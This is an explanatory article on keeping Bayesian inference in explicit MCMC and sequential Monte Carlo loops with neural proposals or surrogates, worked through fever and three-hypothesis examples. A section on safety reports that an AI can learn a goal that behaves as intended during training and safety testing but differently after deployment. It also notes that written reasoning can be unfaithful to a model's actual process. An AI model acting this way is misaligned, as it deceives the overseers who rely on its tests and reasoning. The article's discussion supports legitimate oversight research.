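# Keeping Inference Iteration in Explicit Outer Loops: Neural Proposals Inside MCMC and Sequential Monte Carlo

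## What does it mean to keep the iteration outside the neural network?

Bayesian inference works out how probable each of several hypotheses is, given some evidence. Most problems of practical size can't be solved exactly, so statisticians approximate the answer with a program that repeatedly tries a hypothesis and scores it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) are two standard families of such programs. A designer can train a neural network to do the whole job internally, or can keep the repetition in a hand-written program, the outer loop, which calls a network at each step for a suggestion or a number. Researchers who keep the outer loop want to combine the speed of a trained network with the guarantees of the older programs, and some also want a search that people can watch.

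### Bayes' rule and the sum that grows too large

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e*, which statisticians call its posterior probability:

$$p(h \mid e) = \frac{p(e \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(e \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

Here *p(h)* is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and *p(e | h)* is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

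Suppose a patient has a fever and a doctor is considering two diseases, A and B, which are the only possible causes. Among all the doctor's patients, with or without a fever, 10% have A and 5% have B, independently of each other. Either disease alone causes a fever 80% of the time. Both together cause one 96% of the time, because the chance that neither causes it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of fever | Prior × chance | Posterior |
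|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.855 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| A only | 0.095 | 0.80 | 0.0760 | 65% |
| B only | 0.045 | 0.80 | 0.0360 | 31% |
| A and B | 0.005 | 0.96 | 0.0048 | 4% |

The products add up to 0.1168, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The probability of disease B is now 35%. If a test then confirms disease A, the probability of B drops to 6%, because A already explains the fever. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The doctor therefore has to consider the diseases together, even though they were independent before the fever appeared.

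Two diseases make four hypotheses, and every further disease doubles the count. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011; first published in 1999) studies a medical model of the same form with about 600 diseases and 4,000 possible findings. It has roughly 2<sup>600</sup> disease combinations, a number with 181 digits. A clever algorithm doesn't have to visit them all. Findings that are absent take little computation, because their probability splits into a separate factor for each disease. Findings that are present tie the diseases together, and the work grows exponentially with their number. The best exact method of the time could handle about 20 positive findings, but the hard teaching cases in the study had a median of 36. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that solving the inference problem for those cases would take an average of 50 years on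 the computers of the day. If each extra finding doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more findings.

Approximate inference is also NP-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Jaakkola and Jordan warned against reading too much into that result. Approximate methods work well on many models where exact methods are infeasible.

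### Samplers and amortized networks

A sampler avoids the sum by drawing hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability without computing those probabilities. The posterior is called the sampler's target distribution. To compare "A only" with "B only", the sampler needs only the two products, 0.0760 and 0.0360, whose ratio is about 2.1 whatever the total is. An MCMC sampler holds one hypothesis at a time, proposes a change such as adding disease B, and uses a ratio of this kind to accept or reject it. Over a long run, it visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. An SMC sampler moves a population of candidates through a series of stages, perhaps taking in the findings one by one, and at each stage copies candidates that score well and drops those that score badly.

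The drawback of keeping the iteration outside the network is that it must be repeated for every new case. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a paper on models of quick human decisions, notes that MCMC samples are exact in the limit of a long run, but that the sampler starts from scratch with each dataset.

Amortized inference does most of that computation in advance. In the medical case, a developer would simulate many patients by drawing diseases from the prior and then findings from the diseases, and train a network to recover the diseases from the findings. Inference for a real patient then takes a single pass through the network. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, report that networks which estimate parameters typically take between a few minutes and a few hours to train and then run at least a hundred times faster than classical estimators.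 Their example is a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each requiring a separate inference about carbon dioxide.

Training minimizes the average error over simulated cases, so the error on an unusual case can still be large. *Divide-and-Conquer* names poor generalization as a key limitation of these networks, and notes that training a new one for each experimental design uses up the computation saved. The mistakes can also be structural. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) describes an earlier single-pass method, for models like the fever example, that picked every cause consistent with the evidence and so missed explaining away. Applied to the fever, it would select "A and B", which has a posterior probability of 4%. This was a flaw of one design, and newer networks are more flexible. In *Amortized Factor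 Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained a single network that handles varying priors, likelihoods and numbers of observations, with much less computation per case than a standard MCMC method. They still offer a small outer loop as an option, a round of importance sampling in which a program reweights many draws from the network, because it can improve accuracy further.

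### Why one pass allows only so many steps

A neural network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. Many operations within a layer can run at once, but the number of layers limits how long a calculation can be when every step depends on the last. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network down into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and look for the longest chain of operations between one human-readable point and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 language models, at the longest input each accepts, they calculate upper limits of 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Doubling the input length adds only 20 operations to the larger figure.

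Making the layers wider does little to help. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can solve only problems in a limited class, TC<sup>0</sup>, if its depth is fixed, even when its width grows polynomially with the input. Planning many moves ahead is probably beyond such shallow computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general planning problem.

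Still, the fixed limit of eleven thousand operations is fairly high, since comparing the four fever hypotheses takes only a few dozen. The theorems are evidence against a single pass running a long search that grows with the difficulty of the case, but they allow ample room for a short one.

### Three places for the repetition

When a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass through the network allows, some computation has to be repeated. Designers have put this repetition in an outer loop, in a network that feeds its state back into itself, or in written reasoning.

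An outer loop stores each candidate as an explicit record, which in the medical model is a list of diseases. A person can read every candidate, its score, and the decision to keep or drop it. The operator can halt the program between any two steps and keep the candidates found so far, though a sampler stopped early may approximate the posterior poorly. The operator can also easily rerun the program from a saved point with the same random numbers, from a different starting hypothesis, or with another network. The record does not show why the network suggested one candidate over another.

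A recurrent network iterates internally. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a language model with only eight distinct layers. Two encode the input, four form a block that the model applies repeatedly to its own hidden state, and two turn the result into a prediction. With 32 rounds, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and the model produces no text between rounds.

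The hidden state is a long list of numbers, and the text recovered from it depends on the decoding method. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied two decoding methods to the same hidden state of Huginn. One produced general words such as "answer" and "clarification", and the other produced mostly digits. Other hidden-reasoning models have proved easier to interpret. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined Coconut and CODI, two methods that feed a model's final hidden state back in as its next input. On arithmetic problems, where the models did need their hidden steps, the expected working could be decoded in up to 65–93% of correct answers, depending on the model. The working was harder to decode when the answer was wrong, which makes errors harder to diagnose. The models were small and took just six hidden steps, so the result may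 not carry over to larger systems.

In principle, an operator can stop a recurrent network simply by capping the number of rounds. Some designs give the model part of that choice. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) states the goal of having the model choose how many rounds each token gets. An engineer can also rerun the network from the same starting state and observe the same values. Restarting from a different state is less informative than it is with a sampler, where disagreement between chains is a warning sign. Geiping and colleagues designed their model to settle in the same place wherever it starts, so agreement between runs is little evidence that the answer is right.

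Written reasoning, or chain of thought, puts the repetition into text. The model produces a word or part of a word, reads everything so far, and produces the next. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that *T* written steps let a transformer of constant depth simulate any logical circuit with *T* gates. People can read the text, cut it off at any point, or change a line and let the model continue from there. However, Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that written reasoning is not always faithful to how a model reached its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) favour monitoring it but call the method imperfect and possibly fragile. Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was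 unintentional.

Computation can also move between written text and hidden loops. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that a looped transformer can simulate a general-purpose computer while dividing the number of written steps by the number of loops per token. With ten loops per token, the same computation takes about a tenth as much text. Model designers therefore partly decide how much of a calculation people can read.

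### Proposing and estimating

A network can do two different jobs inside an outer loop. One is to propose candidates. A proposal network suggests a candidate and reports the probability of suggesting it. In *Using probabilistic programs as proposals*, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2018) explain that samplers with generic proposals keep their long-run guarantees but can be very slow, and that a network trained on earlier cases can direct them to the probable regions. The loop still scores each candidate against the target distribution, and it uses the reported probability to correct for the network suggesting some candidates more often than others.

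A network that supplies local estimates returns a number that the outer loop uses in its calculations. The network might estimate how promising a partial candidate is, or approximate a likelihood that scientists can simulate from but cannot write down. *Amortized Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2024) describes such work as amortizing one component of an algorithm and leaving the rest unchanged.

Errors in a proposal network and in an estimating network have different effects. If a proposal network seldom suggests "A and B", the sampler takes longer to find that hypothesis. If an estimating network gives the chance of fever under both diseases as 50% when the true figure is 96%, and the loop has no other source for that figure, the posterior for "A and B" comes out near 2% instead of 4%, however long the sampler runs.

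### Why safety researchers care where the search happens

Anyone can look up the objective of a hand-written sampler, which is to draw hypotheses in proportion to prior times likelihood. When training produces the search, developers know the objective they trained for, but the network may have learned a different one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI can learn a goal that leads to the intended behaviour throughout training and safety testing but to different behaviour after deployment. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and does not pursue goals in the world. A hand-written search can still have a bad objective. For example, a sampler with a mistaken medical model will return mistaken diagnoses, but people can inspect the model and correct it. Hard-coding the search may also reduce the pressure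 on training to create another one inside the network.

The search could migrate back into the network if training favours a proposal network that compares many candidates internally before suggesting one. The outer loop would still record every suggestion, but not the comparisons that determined it.

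## How does a sampler correct a wrong guess from a network?

A sampler compares each candidate's probability under the target distribution with how often the network proposes it. Candidates that the network proposes too rarely then count for more, and those it proposes too often for less. Metropolis–Hastings, importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo make this comparison in different ways.

Suppose exactly one of three hypotheses, A, B and C, is true, and an investigator has two findings that bear on the question. A poor network proposes the hypotheses with the probabilities in the last column.

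| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of both findings | Prior × chance | Target probability | Proposal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The products add up to 0.1, which is the normalizing constant, *Z*. The network's proposals are close to the prior, so they barely reflect the findings, and half the time the network proposes the least probable hypothesis. Using the network alone would put the probability of A at 20% instead of 60%.

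A sampler is unnecessary with only three hypotheses. In a large problem, the samplers need only the proposal probabilities and the products for the candidates they try.

### Metropolis–Hastings

Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, calculated the properties of a substance made of interacting particles by moving one particle at a time. The program kept every move that lowered the energy, and kept a move that raised it with a probability that fell as the increase grew. On the Los Alamos computer MANIAC, one round of moves for 224 particles took about three minutes. The more obvious method, placing all the particles at random many times and weighting each arrangement by its probability, was impractical for densely packed particles because almost every arrangement would have had a tiny weight.

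Their rule works if the program is as likely to propose a move as its reverse, which is seldom true of a trained network. Hastings (1970), in *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications*, extended the rule to lopsided proposals. Suppose the sampler is at hypothesis *x* and the network proposes *y* with probability *q(y | x)*. With *π* for the target distribution, the sampler accepts the move with probability

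$$\alpha(x, y) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(y)\,q(x \mid y)}{\pi(x)\,q(y \mid x)}\right)$$

If the sampler rejects the move, it stays at *x* and counts *x* again. The acceptance probability uses the target only as a ratio, so the normalizing constant *Z* cancels, and the program can use 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 in place of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

In the example, the network's proposal probabilities don't depend on the sampler's current hypothesis, which makes this an independence sampler. It accepts a move from *x* to *y* with probability min(1, *w(y)/w(x)*), where *w(x) = π(x)/q(x)* is the importance weight of hypothesis *x*. The weights are 0.6/0.2 = 3 for A, 0.3/0.3 = 1 for B and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for C.

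| Current hypothesis | Accepts A | Accepts B | Accepts C | Average over proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 1/15 | 0.33 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.60 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The sampler always accepts a proposal of A, but when it is at A it accepts only one in 15 proposals of C on average. In the long run it spends 60% of its time at A, 30% at B and 10% at C, so its average acceptance rate is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.48. This rate includes proposals of the hypothesis the sampler already holds, so the sampler changes hypothesis in only 22% of steps. Hastings advised users to record how often the sampler stays at the same hypothesis, because a high rate can indicate a poor starting point, a poor proposal or a bug.

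The next table gives the probability that the sampler is at each hypothesis after a number of steps, when it starts from a single draw from the network.

| Steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.287 |
| 5 | 0.547 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 0.593 | 0.305 | 0.102 |
| 20 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

Each step removes a third of the remaining error in the probability of A. The network itself stays just as wrong, and at step 20 it still proposes C half the time.

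### Why the long-run answer is right

The proof uses a condition called detailed balance: once the sampler has settled, it moves from *x* to *y* as often as it moves from *y* to *x*. A move from *x* to *y* happens when the sampler is at *x*, the network proposes *y*, and the sampler accepts. Multiplying the three probabilities gives

$$\pi(x)\,q(y \mid x)\,\alpha(x,y) = \min\big(\pi(x)\,q(y \mid x),\ \pi(y)\,q(x \mid y)\big)$$

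The right-hand side stays the same if *x* and *y* trade places, so moves from *x* to *y* are as frequent as moves from *y* to *x*. In the example, 6% of all steps go from A to B and 6% go from B to A, with 2% each way between A and C and 3% each way between B and C. Every hypothesis therefore gains as much probability as it loses, so once the sampler has reached the target distribution, further steps preserve it.

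The sampler must also be able to reach any hypothesis from any other in a finite number of steps. Otherwise it could stay in one part of the target distribution and never reach the rest. Hastings noted that users have to check this separately in each application.

When the sampler rejects a proposal, it stays at the old state, and Metropolis and colleagues pointed out that the program must count that state again. In the example, a programmer who recorded only the accepted proposals would find A in about 42% of the records instead of 60%, because the sampler rejects most often when it is at A.

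*AMAGOLD* (Zhang, Cooper and De Sa, 2020) compares two samplers that follow noisy estimates of the slope of a target with two peaks. The sampler without an accept-or-reject test settled on the wrong distribution, and was furthest off when it took large steps. The paper's own sampler applied the test once every ten steps and stayed close to the target. A designer can therefore run a fast, biased procedure for several steps and correct them all with one test, which spreads the test's computation over those steps.

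The same argument applies to proposals from neural networks. Spanbauer, Freer and Mansinghka (2020), in *Deep Involutive Generative Models for Neural MCMC*, note that samplers with learned proposals can be guaranteed to converge to the correct distribution, whereas a network that approximates the posterior directly can remain biased. They add that a sampler with a perfect proposal would converge in one step. In the example, a perfect network would propose A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, all the weights would be 1, and the sampler would accept every proposal. A worse network makes the sampler slower but doesn't change the distribution the sampler converges to.

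### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps every draw and gives it a weight. The program draws *N* candidates from the network, weights each by the target probability divided by the proposal probability, and estimates the probability of a hypothesis as its share of the total weight. These are the expected results for 1,000 draws:

| Hypothesis | Draws | Weight | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
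| A | 200 | 3 | 600 | 60% |
| B | 300 | 1 | 300 | 30% |
| C | 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 10% |

A program that doesn't have the value of *Z* would compute 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, 0.03/0.3 = 0.1 and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Each weight is a tenth of the one in the table, so the shares are the same.

The correction has a price, because the 200 draws of A carry most of the weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compute as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

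$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{200 \times 9 + 300 \times 1 + 500 \times 0.04} \approx 472$$

Each draw from the poor network thus counts as roughly 0.47 of a draw from the target, though the actual precision depends on what is being estimated. By the standard large-sample formula, 1,000 weighted draws estimate the probability of A about as precisely as 595 independent draws from the target. For C, they are about as precise as 2,400 independent draws, because the network proposes C so often.

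The independence sampler's acceptance rate of 0.48 is not directly comparable to the 0.47, because successive states of an MCMC sampler are correlated. In the example, the sampler accepts about 480 of 1,000 proposals, but the 1,000 steps estimate the probability of A only about as well as 200 independent draws.

Importance sampling therefore makes better use of this network. It is weaker on larger problems, where the network has to guess a whole answer at once. Hastings warned that with many dimensions the weights may all be extremely small, or a few may be extremely large. Dai, Heng and colleagues (2020) write in *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers* that simple importance sampling "can fail spectacularly" if the proposal and the target are far apart, and the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between them. An MCMC sampler can instead propose a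 small change to its current candidate, but its steps have to run one after another, while importance sampling can make all its draws at the same time.

### What the program must know

The guarantees depend on three conditions. First, the network must be able to propose every hypothesis that has nonzero target probability. If this network never proposed A, importance sampling would converge on 75% for B and 25% for C. An MCMC sampler may reach a hypothesis through intermediate ones, and a designer can mix the network's proposals with simple random ones to ensure that the sampler can reach every such hypothesis.

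The program also has to know the network's actual probability of making each proposal. If it wrongly treated the three proposals as equally likely, the weights would be 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and the estimate for A would converge on 46%. More draws would not correct the error. Metropolis–Hastings also needs the probability of the reverse move.

These probabilities are easy to get from a network that outputs a list of them. They are harder to get if the proposal program makes hidden random choices, because many combinations of those choices may lead to the same candidate, and the true proposal probability is a sum over all of them. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka prove that an estimate can replace the exact probability. Their method keeps the run that produced the candidate, reruns the program several times with the output held fixed, and averages the output probabilities over all the runs. Importance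 sampling and Metropolis–Hastings still have the correct target with this estimate, even if it uses only the original run. More reruns bring their behaviour closer to that of a sampler with exact probabilities. The proof covers discrete choices and applies only to estimates built in this way, not to any rough estimate from a network.

To handle the reverse move, Spanbauer and colleagues use a network that is its own inverse, so applying it twice returns the starting point. When the network proposes a move, it also produces the random input that would reverse that move, which makes the acceptance probability easy to calculate.

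The last condition is that the program can evaluate the target for any candidate, up to a constant factor. In the example, it multiplies the candidate's prior probability by the chance of the findings given that candidate. The proofs depend on these numbers being right.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Weights become very uneven when a candidate has many parts. If a network has to answer ten separate questions at once, each exactly like the example, the weights multiply, and a draw that was worth 0.47 of an independent draw is now worth 0.47<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 1,800. A million draws would be worth about 545. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019), in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, explain that the variance of importance sampling generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their example with five candidates over six steps, a single candidate holds nearly all the weight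 by the end.

Sequential Monte Carlo spreads the work over stages. It grew out of particle filters, which researchers developed in the early 1990s to track changing systems as new measurements arrived. *Sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra, 2006) set out a general method for sampling from a sequence of distributions over the same set of possibilities. The designer chooses a sequence that starts with a distribution that is easy to sample from and ends at the target, and the program carries a population of candidates, called particles, through it. The program repeats three operations at each stage.

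First it proposes, by extending or changing each particle. Then it weights each particle for the new stage. Suppose a particle is a candidate built up piece by piece. Let *s<sub>t</sub>* be its first *t* pieces, *γ<sub>t</sub>* the unnormalized target at stage *t*, and *q<sub>t</sub>* the probability with which the network adds the newest piece. The weight is then

$$\tilde w_t = \frac{\gamma_t(s_t)}{q_t(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\;\gamma_{t-1}(s_{t-1})}$$

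This is again target divided by proposal, but only for the newest piece. Finally, the program resamples by drawing a new population from the old one in proportion to the weights, so particles with high weights are copied several times and those with low weights tend to disappear. All the particles then start the next stage with equal weights.

When the particles are complete hypotheses that the program changes from stage to stage, the formula also needs a probability for the reverse change, which the designer may choose. In an earlier report, also titled *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, Del Moral and Doucet (2002) point out that the resulting weight generalizes the Metropolis–Hastings ratio. Where Metropolis–Hastings would probably reject a move, sequential Monte Carlo makes the move and gives the particle a low weight.

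In the example, each of the two findings is a natural stage. The chance of the first finding is 0.8 under A, 0.8 under B and 0.2 under C. The chance of the second is 0.3 under A, 0.15 under B and 0.1 under C. The network proposes 1,000 particles at the start, and each particle keeps its hypothesis between stages unless resampling replaces the particle. The table gives expected counts.

| Stage | A | B | C | Average weight |
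|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles proposed by the network | 200 | 300 | 500 | |
| Weight after the first finding | 1 | 0.667 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Particles after resampling | 400 | 400 | 200 | |
| Weight after the second finding | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Particles after resampling | 600 | 300 | 100 | |

After the first finding, the weight for A is the prior times the chance of the finding, divided by the proposal probability, which gives 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 1. After the second finding, the weight is just the chance of that finding, because the first stage has already corrected for the network.

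Resampling fills the population with copies, which does no harm with three hypotheses but leaves fewer distinct candidates in a larger problem. Programs often add MCMC steps after resampling to spread the copies out, and a network can propose those moves too.

In the ten-question problem with 1,000 particles, the estimate of the normalizing constant has a standard deviation of 135% of the true value without resampling, and 11% with resampling after each question. The method looks especially good here because the ten questions are independent. When the parts of a problem interact, resampling can discard a partial candidate that later evidence would have favoured. Naesseth and colleagues report that resampling removes the problem of concentrated weights for some models, and that for others it still tends to give more accurate estimates than plain importance sampling. They also advise introducing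 the data early, so that the intermediate targets steer particles in a useful direction.

Chan and colleagues apply the method to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one demonstration, they look for sentences that are probable after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two prompts' token probabilities at each step favours bland openings, and gives too much probability to endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Scoring whole sentences under both prompts corrects this. Their sampler can use the step-by-step product as its proposal and the whole-sentence score as its target, with weights that correct for the difference between the two. It resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a set fraction of the number of particles.

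### An unbiased estimate of the normalizing constant

Sequential Monte Carlo also produces an estimate of *Z*, the total probability of the evidence under the model, which statisticians use to compare models. Dai and colleagues note that *Z* is difficult to estimate from MCMC runs alone. Here the program just averages the weights at each stage and multiplies the averages:

$$\hat Z = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde w_t^{\,i}$$

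In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the correct value. An actual run would give an estimate somewhat above or below it, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value over independent runs is exactly *Z* for any number of particles.

For importance sampling the proof takes one line. The program draws *x* with probability *q(x)* and gives it the weight *γ(x)/q(x)*, so the average weight is

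$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{\gamma(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x \gamma(x) = Z$$

The network's probabilities cancel, so a poor network doesn't bias the estimate.

Resampling seems to spoil this argument, because the particles in later stages depend on one another. However, a second cancellation takes care of it. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the weight of particle *i* after the first finding, and *v<sub>i</sub>* the chance of the second finding under its hypothesis. Del Moral and Doucet require that the expected number of copies of a particle be *N* times its share of the weight. Given the first-stage particles, the expected average weight at the second stage is therefore Σ*a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*a<sub>i</sub>*. The estimate multiplies this by the first-stage average, Σ*a<sub>i</sub>* / *N*:

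$$\frac{\sum_i a_i}{N} \times \frac{\sum_i a_i v_i}{\sum_i a_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i v_i$$

*a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>* is the ordinary importance weight for both findings together, so the right-hand side is the importance sampling estimate, and its average is *Z*. With more stages, repeating this step removes the rounds of resampling one at a time. An appendix to *Multilevel particle filter* (2015) gives the general proof by induction, and *Graphical model inference* (2019) shows that the product formula also holds for programs that resample only when the weights become too uneven. *Reverse Diffusion Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) proves the same property for a recent diffusion-based sampler.

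### Why unbiased does not mean accurate

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in almost every run. With a single draw from the example network, the estimate of *Z* is 0.3 with probability 0.2, 0.1 with probability 0.3, and 0.02 with probability 0.5. These average to the true value of 0.1, but half the time the estimate is only a fifth of that. The standard deviation falls from 106% of the true value with one draw to 11% with 100 draws and 1% with 10,000.

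A worse network makes the estimate more lopsided. If the network proposed A only once in 1,000 draws, about nine in ten runs of 100 draws would miss it and put *Z* near 0.04, and nearly all the others would put it above 0.6. Hastings warned of this kind of error, in which a sample misses a small but important region and the calculated standard deviation is deceptively small.

As Chan and colleagues note, the estimated probabilities of the hypotheses approach the target as the number of samples grows but are biased for any finite number. The sampler corrects the network only by comparing draws with one another. A single draw gets 100% of the weight whatever it is, so the average estimate for A is 20%, the same as the network's own figure. The average rises to 32% with two draws and to about 59% with 100.

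People combining short runs should therefore weight each run's answer by that run's estimate of *Z*. A plain average of the answers from a million single-draw runs would still put A at 20%. The weighted average would be near 60%, because it is the same calculation as importance sampling with a million draws.

Chan and colleagues used only ten particles in most of their experiments, and found that adding particles brought the samples closer to the target. Closer samples gave more accurate answers only for some targets. Closer approximation mostly went with higher accuracy when they combined two models by a rule that favours text to which both assign high probability, but the relationship was weak and mostly negative when they averaged the models' probabilities. They had expected no gain from averaging, because even perfect samples from the averaged distribution would only match the two models'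 average accuracy.

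## Which of the network's errors does the sampler leave in place?

As in the fever example, the sampler leaves a network's errors in the answer when the network supplies a number that defines the target. When the network just influences which candidates the program tries, its errors only make the program slower. A designer can use the same network in either role.

Suppose that in the earlier example, the exact chance of the findings under hypotheses A, B and C is slow to compute, so the designer trains a second network, called a surrogate, to estimate it. The surrogate is right for B and C, but its estimate for A is half the true value.

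| Hypothesis | Prior | True chance of findings | Estimated chance | True product | Estimated product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The long-run probability of A is still 60% if the program uses the estimates to screen candidates before an exact test, or to guide a particle sampler that applies the exact score at the end. If the estimates replace the exact calculation, the probability of A is 43%.

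### Screening candidates before an exact test

An ordinary Metropolis–Hastings sampler computes the exact score of every new candidate, including those it is almost certain to reject. Delayed acceptance avoids much of that work with two tests. The first is the usual Metropolis–Hastings test with the surrogate's product, *γ̂*, in place of the true product, *γ*. If the candidate fails, the program drops it without computing the exact score. If it passes, the program computes the exact score and accepts the move with probability

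$$\alpha_2(x, y) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\gamma(y)\,/\,\hat\gamma(y)}{\gamma(x)\,/\,\hat\gamma(x)}\right)$$

The second test corrects the first because the first satisfies detailed balance for the surrogate's target. If *α*<sub>1</sub> is the chance of passing the first test, then

$$\hat\gamma(x)\,q(y \mid x)\,\alpha_1(x,y) = \hat\gamma(y)\,q(x \mid y)\,\alpha_1(y,x)$$

The moves that pass the first test are the proposals for the second. By this equation, the probability of proposing the reverse move and passing the first test, divided by the same probability for the forward move, is *γ̂(x)/γ̂(y)*. Putting that ratio into the Metropolis–Hastings formula gives *α*<sub>2</sub>.

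Suppose the sampler is at A and the first network proposes B, using the same proposal probabilities as before (0.2, 0.3 and 0.5). B passes the first test two times in three. If it does, it passes the second test half the time, because the surrogate's score for A was half the true one. The overall acceptance probability is 1/3, exactly as in the sampler without a surrogate. Moves from B to A always pass both tests. The sampler needs an exact score in 30% of its steps, compared with 74% for the ordinary sampler, which needs one whenever it proposes a different hypothesis. With only three hypotheses, a program would store the scores, but stored scores would rarely help in a large problem, where almost every candidate is new.

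Together, the two tests never accept a move more often than the single exact test would, so a bad surrogate slows the sampler. If the surrogate gave A a hundredth of its true product, the sampler would still spend 60% of its time at A in the long run, but it would enter or leave A in about 1% of steps instead of 16%. If the surrogate gave A zero, the sampler would never reach A from B or C.

### Replacing the exact likelihood

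Without the second test, the sampler's target is the surrogate's posterior, and A gets 0.03/0.07, or 43%. The sampler's usual diagnostics don't detect the error, because they compare the proposals with the target the program was given. A proposal network that matched the surrogate's posterior perfectly would still give the wrong answer, but its samples would have equal weights and a full effective sample size.

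The error can also grow with the evidence, even though more data normally makes a posterior more accurate. If a network underestimates the chance of each finding under A by 10%, and is right about the other hypotheses, then after 20 independent findings its odds for A are 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about an eighth, of the correct odds.

A designer who can run a few exact calculations can correct the result afterwards by weighting each sample by the true product divided by the estimated one. This gives A double weight, which restores 60%. Scientists who can simulate a process but can't write down its likelihood have no exact score for this correction. They can check the network on simulated cases with known answers, though real cases may differ from the simulated ones.

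In text generation, too, a trained network can form part of the target. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) sample sentences that fit a grammatical structure chosen by the user. Their target multiplies a language model's probability for the sentence by a second network's probability that the sentence has the requested structure. With a well-chosen proposal, the overlap between the requested and actual structures rose from 12 to 94 on a 100-point scale for the small, old model GPT2-large, so the second network is clearly good enough to be useful. But if that network overrates a sentence tenfold, the sentence appears ten times too often relative to sentences the network scores correctly, and extra particles don't correct the error.

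### Guiding unfinished candidates

The same study also uses learned estimates without changing the target distribution. A particle sampler that builds a sentence word by word must choose which unfinished sentences to copy before it can compute their final scores. A twist function, which Xefteri and colleagues call a shaping function, estimates the average final score of an unfinished sentence over the language model's possible completions.

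Let *ψ* be the twist function, *φ* the true final score, and *y*<sub>1:*t*</sub> the first *t* words. At each step, the program multiplies the particle's weight by the new estimate divided by the old one. When the sentence is complete, it divides out the last estimate and multiplies by the true score. Leaving aside the usual correction for the proposal, the weight is

$$\psi(\varnothing)\cdot\frac{\psi(y_{1:1})}{\psi(\varnothing)}\cdot\frac{\psi(y_{1:2})}{\psi(y_{1:1})}\cdots\frac{\psi(y_{1:N})}{\psi(y_{1:N-1})}\cdot\frac{\varphi(y_{1:N})}{\psi(y_{1:N})} = \varphi(y_{1:N})$$

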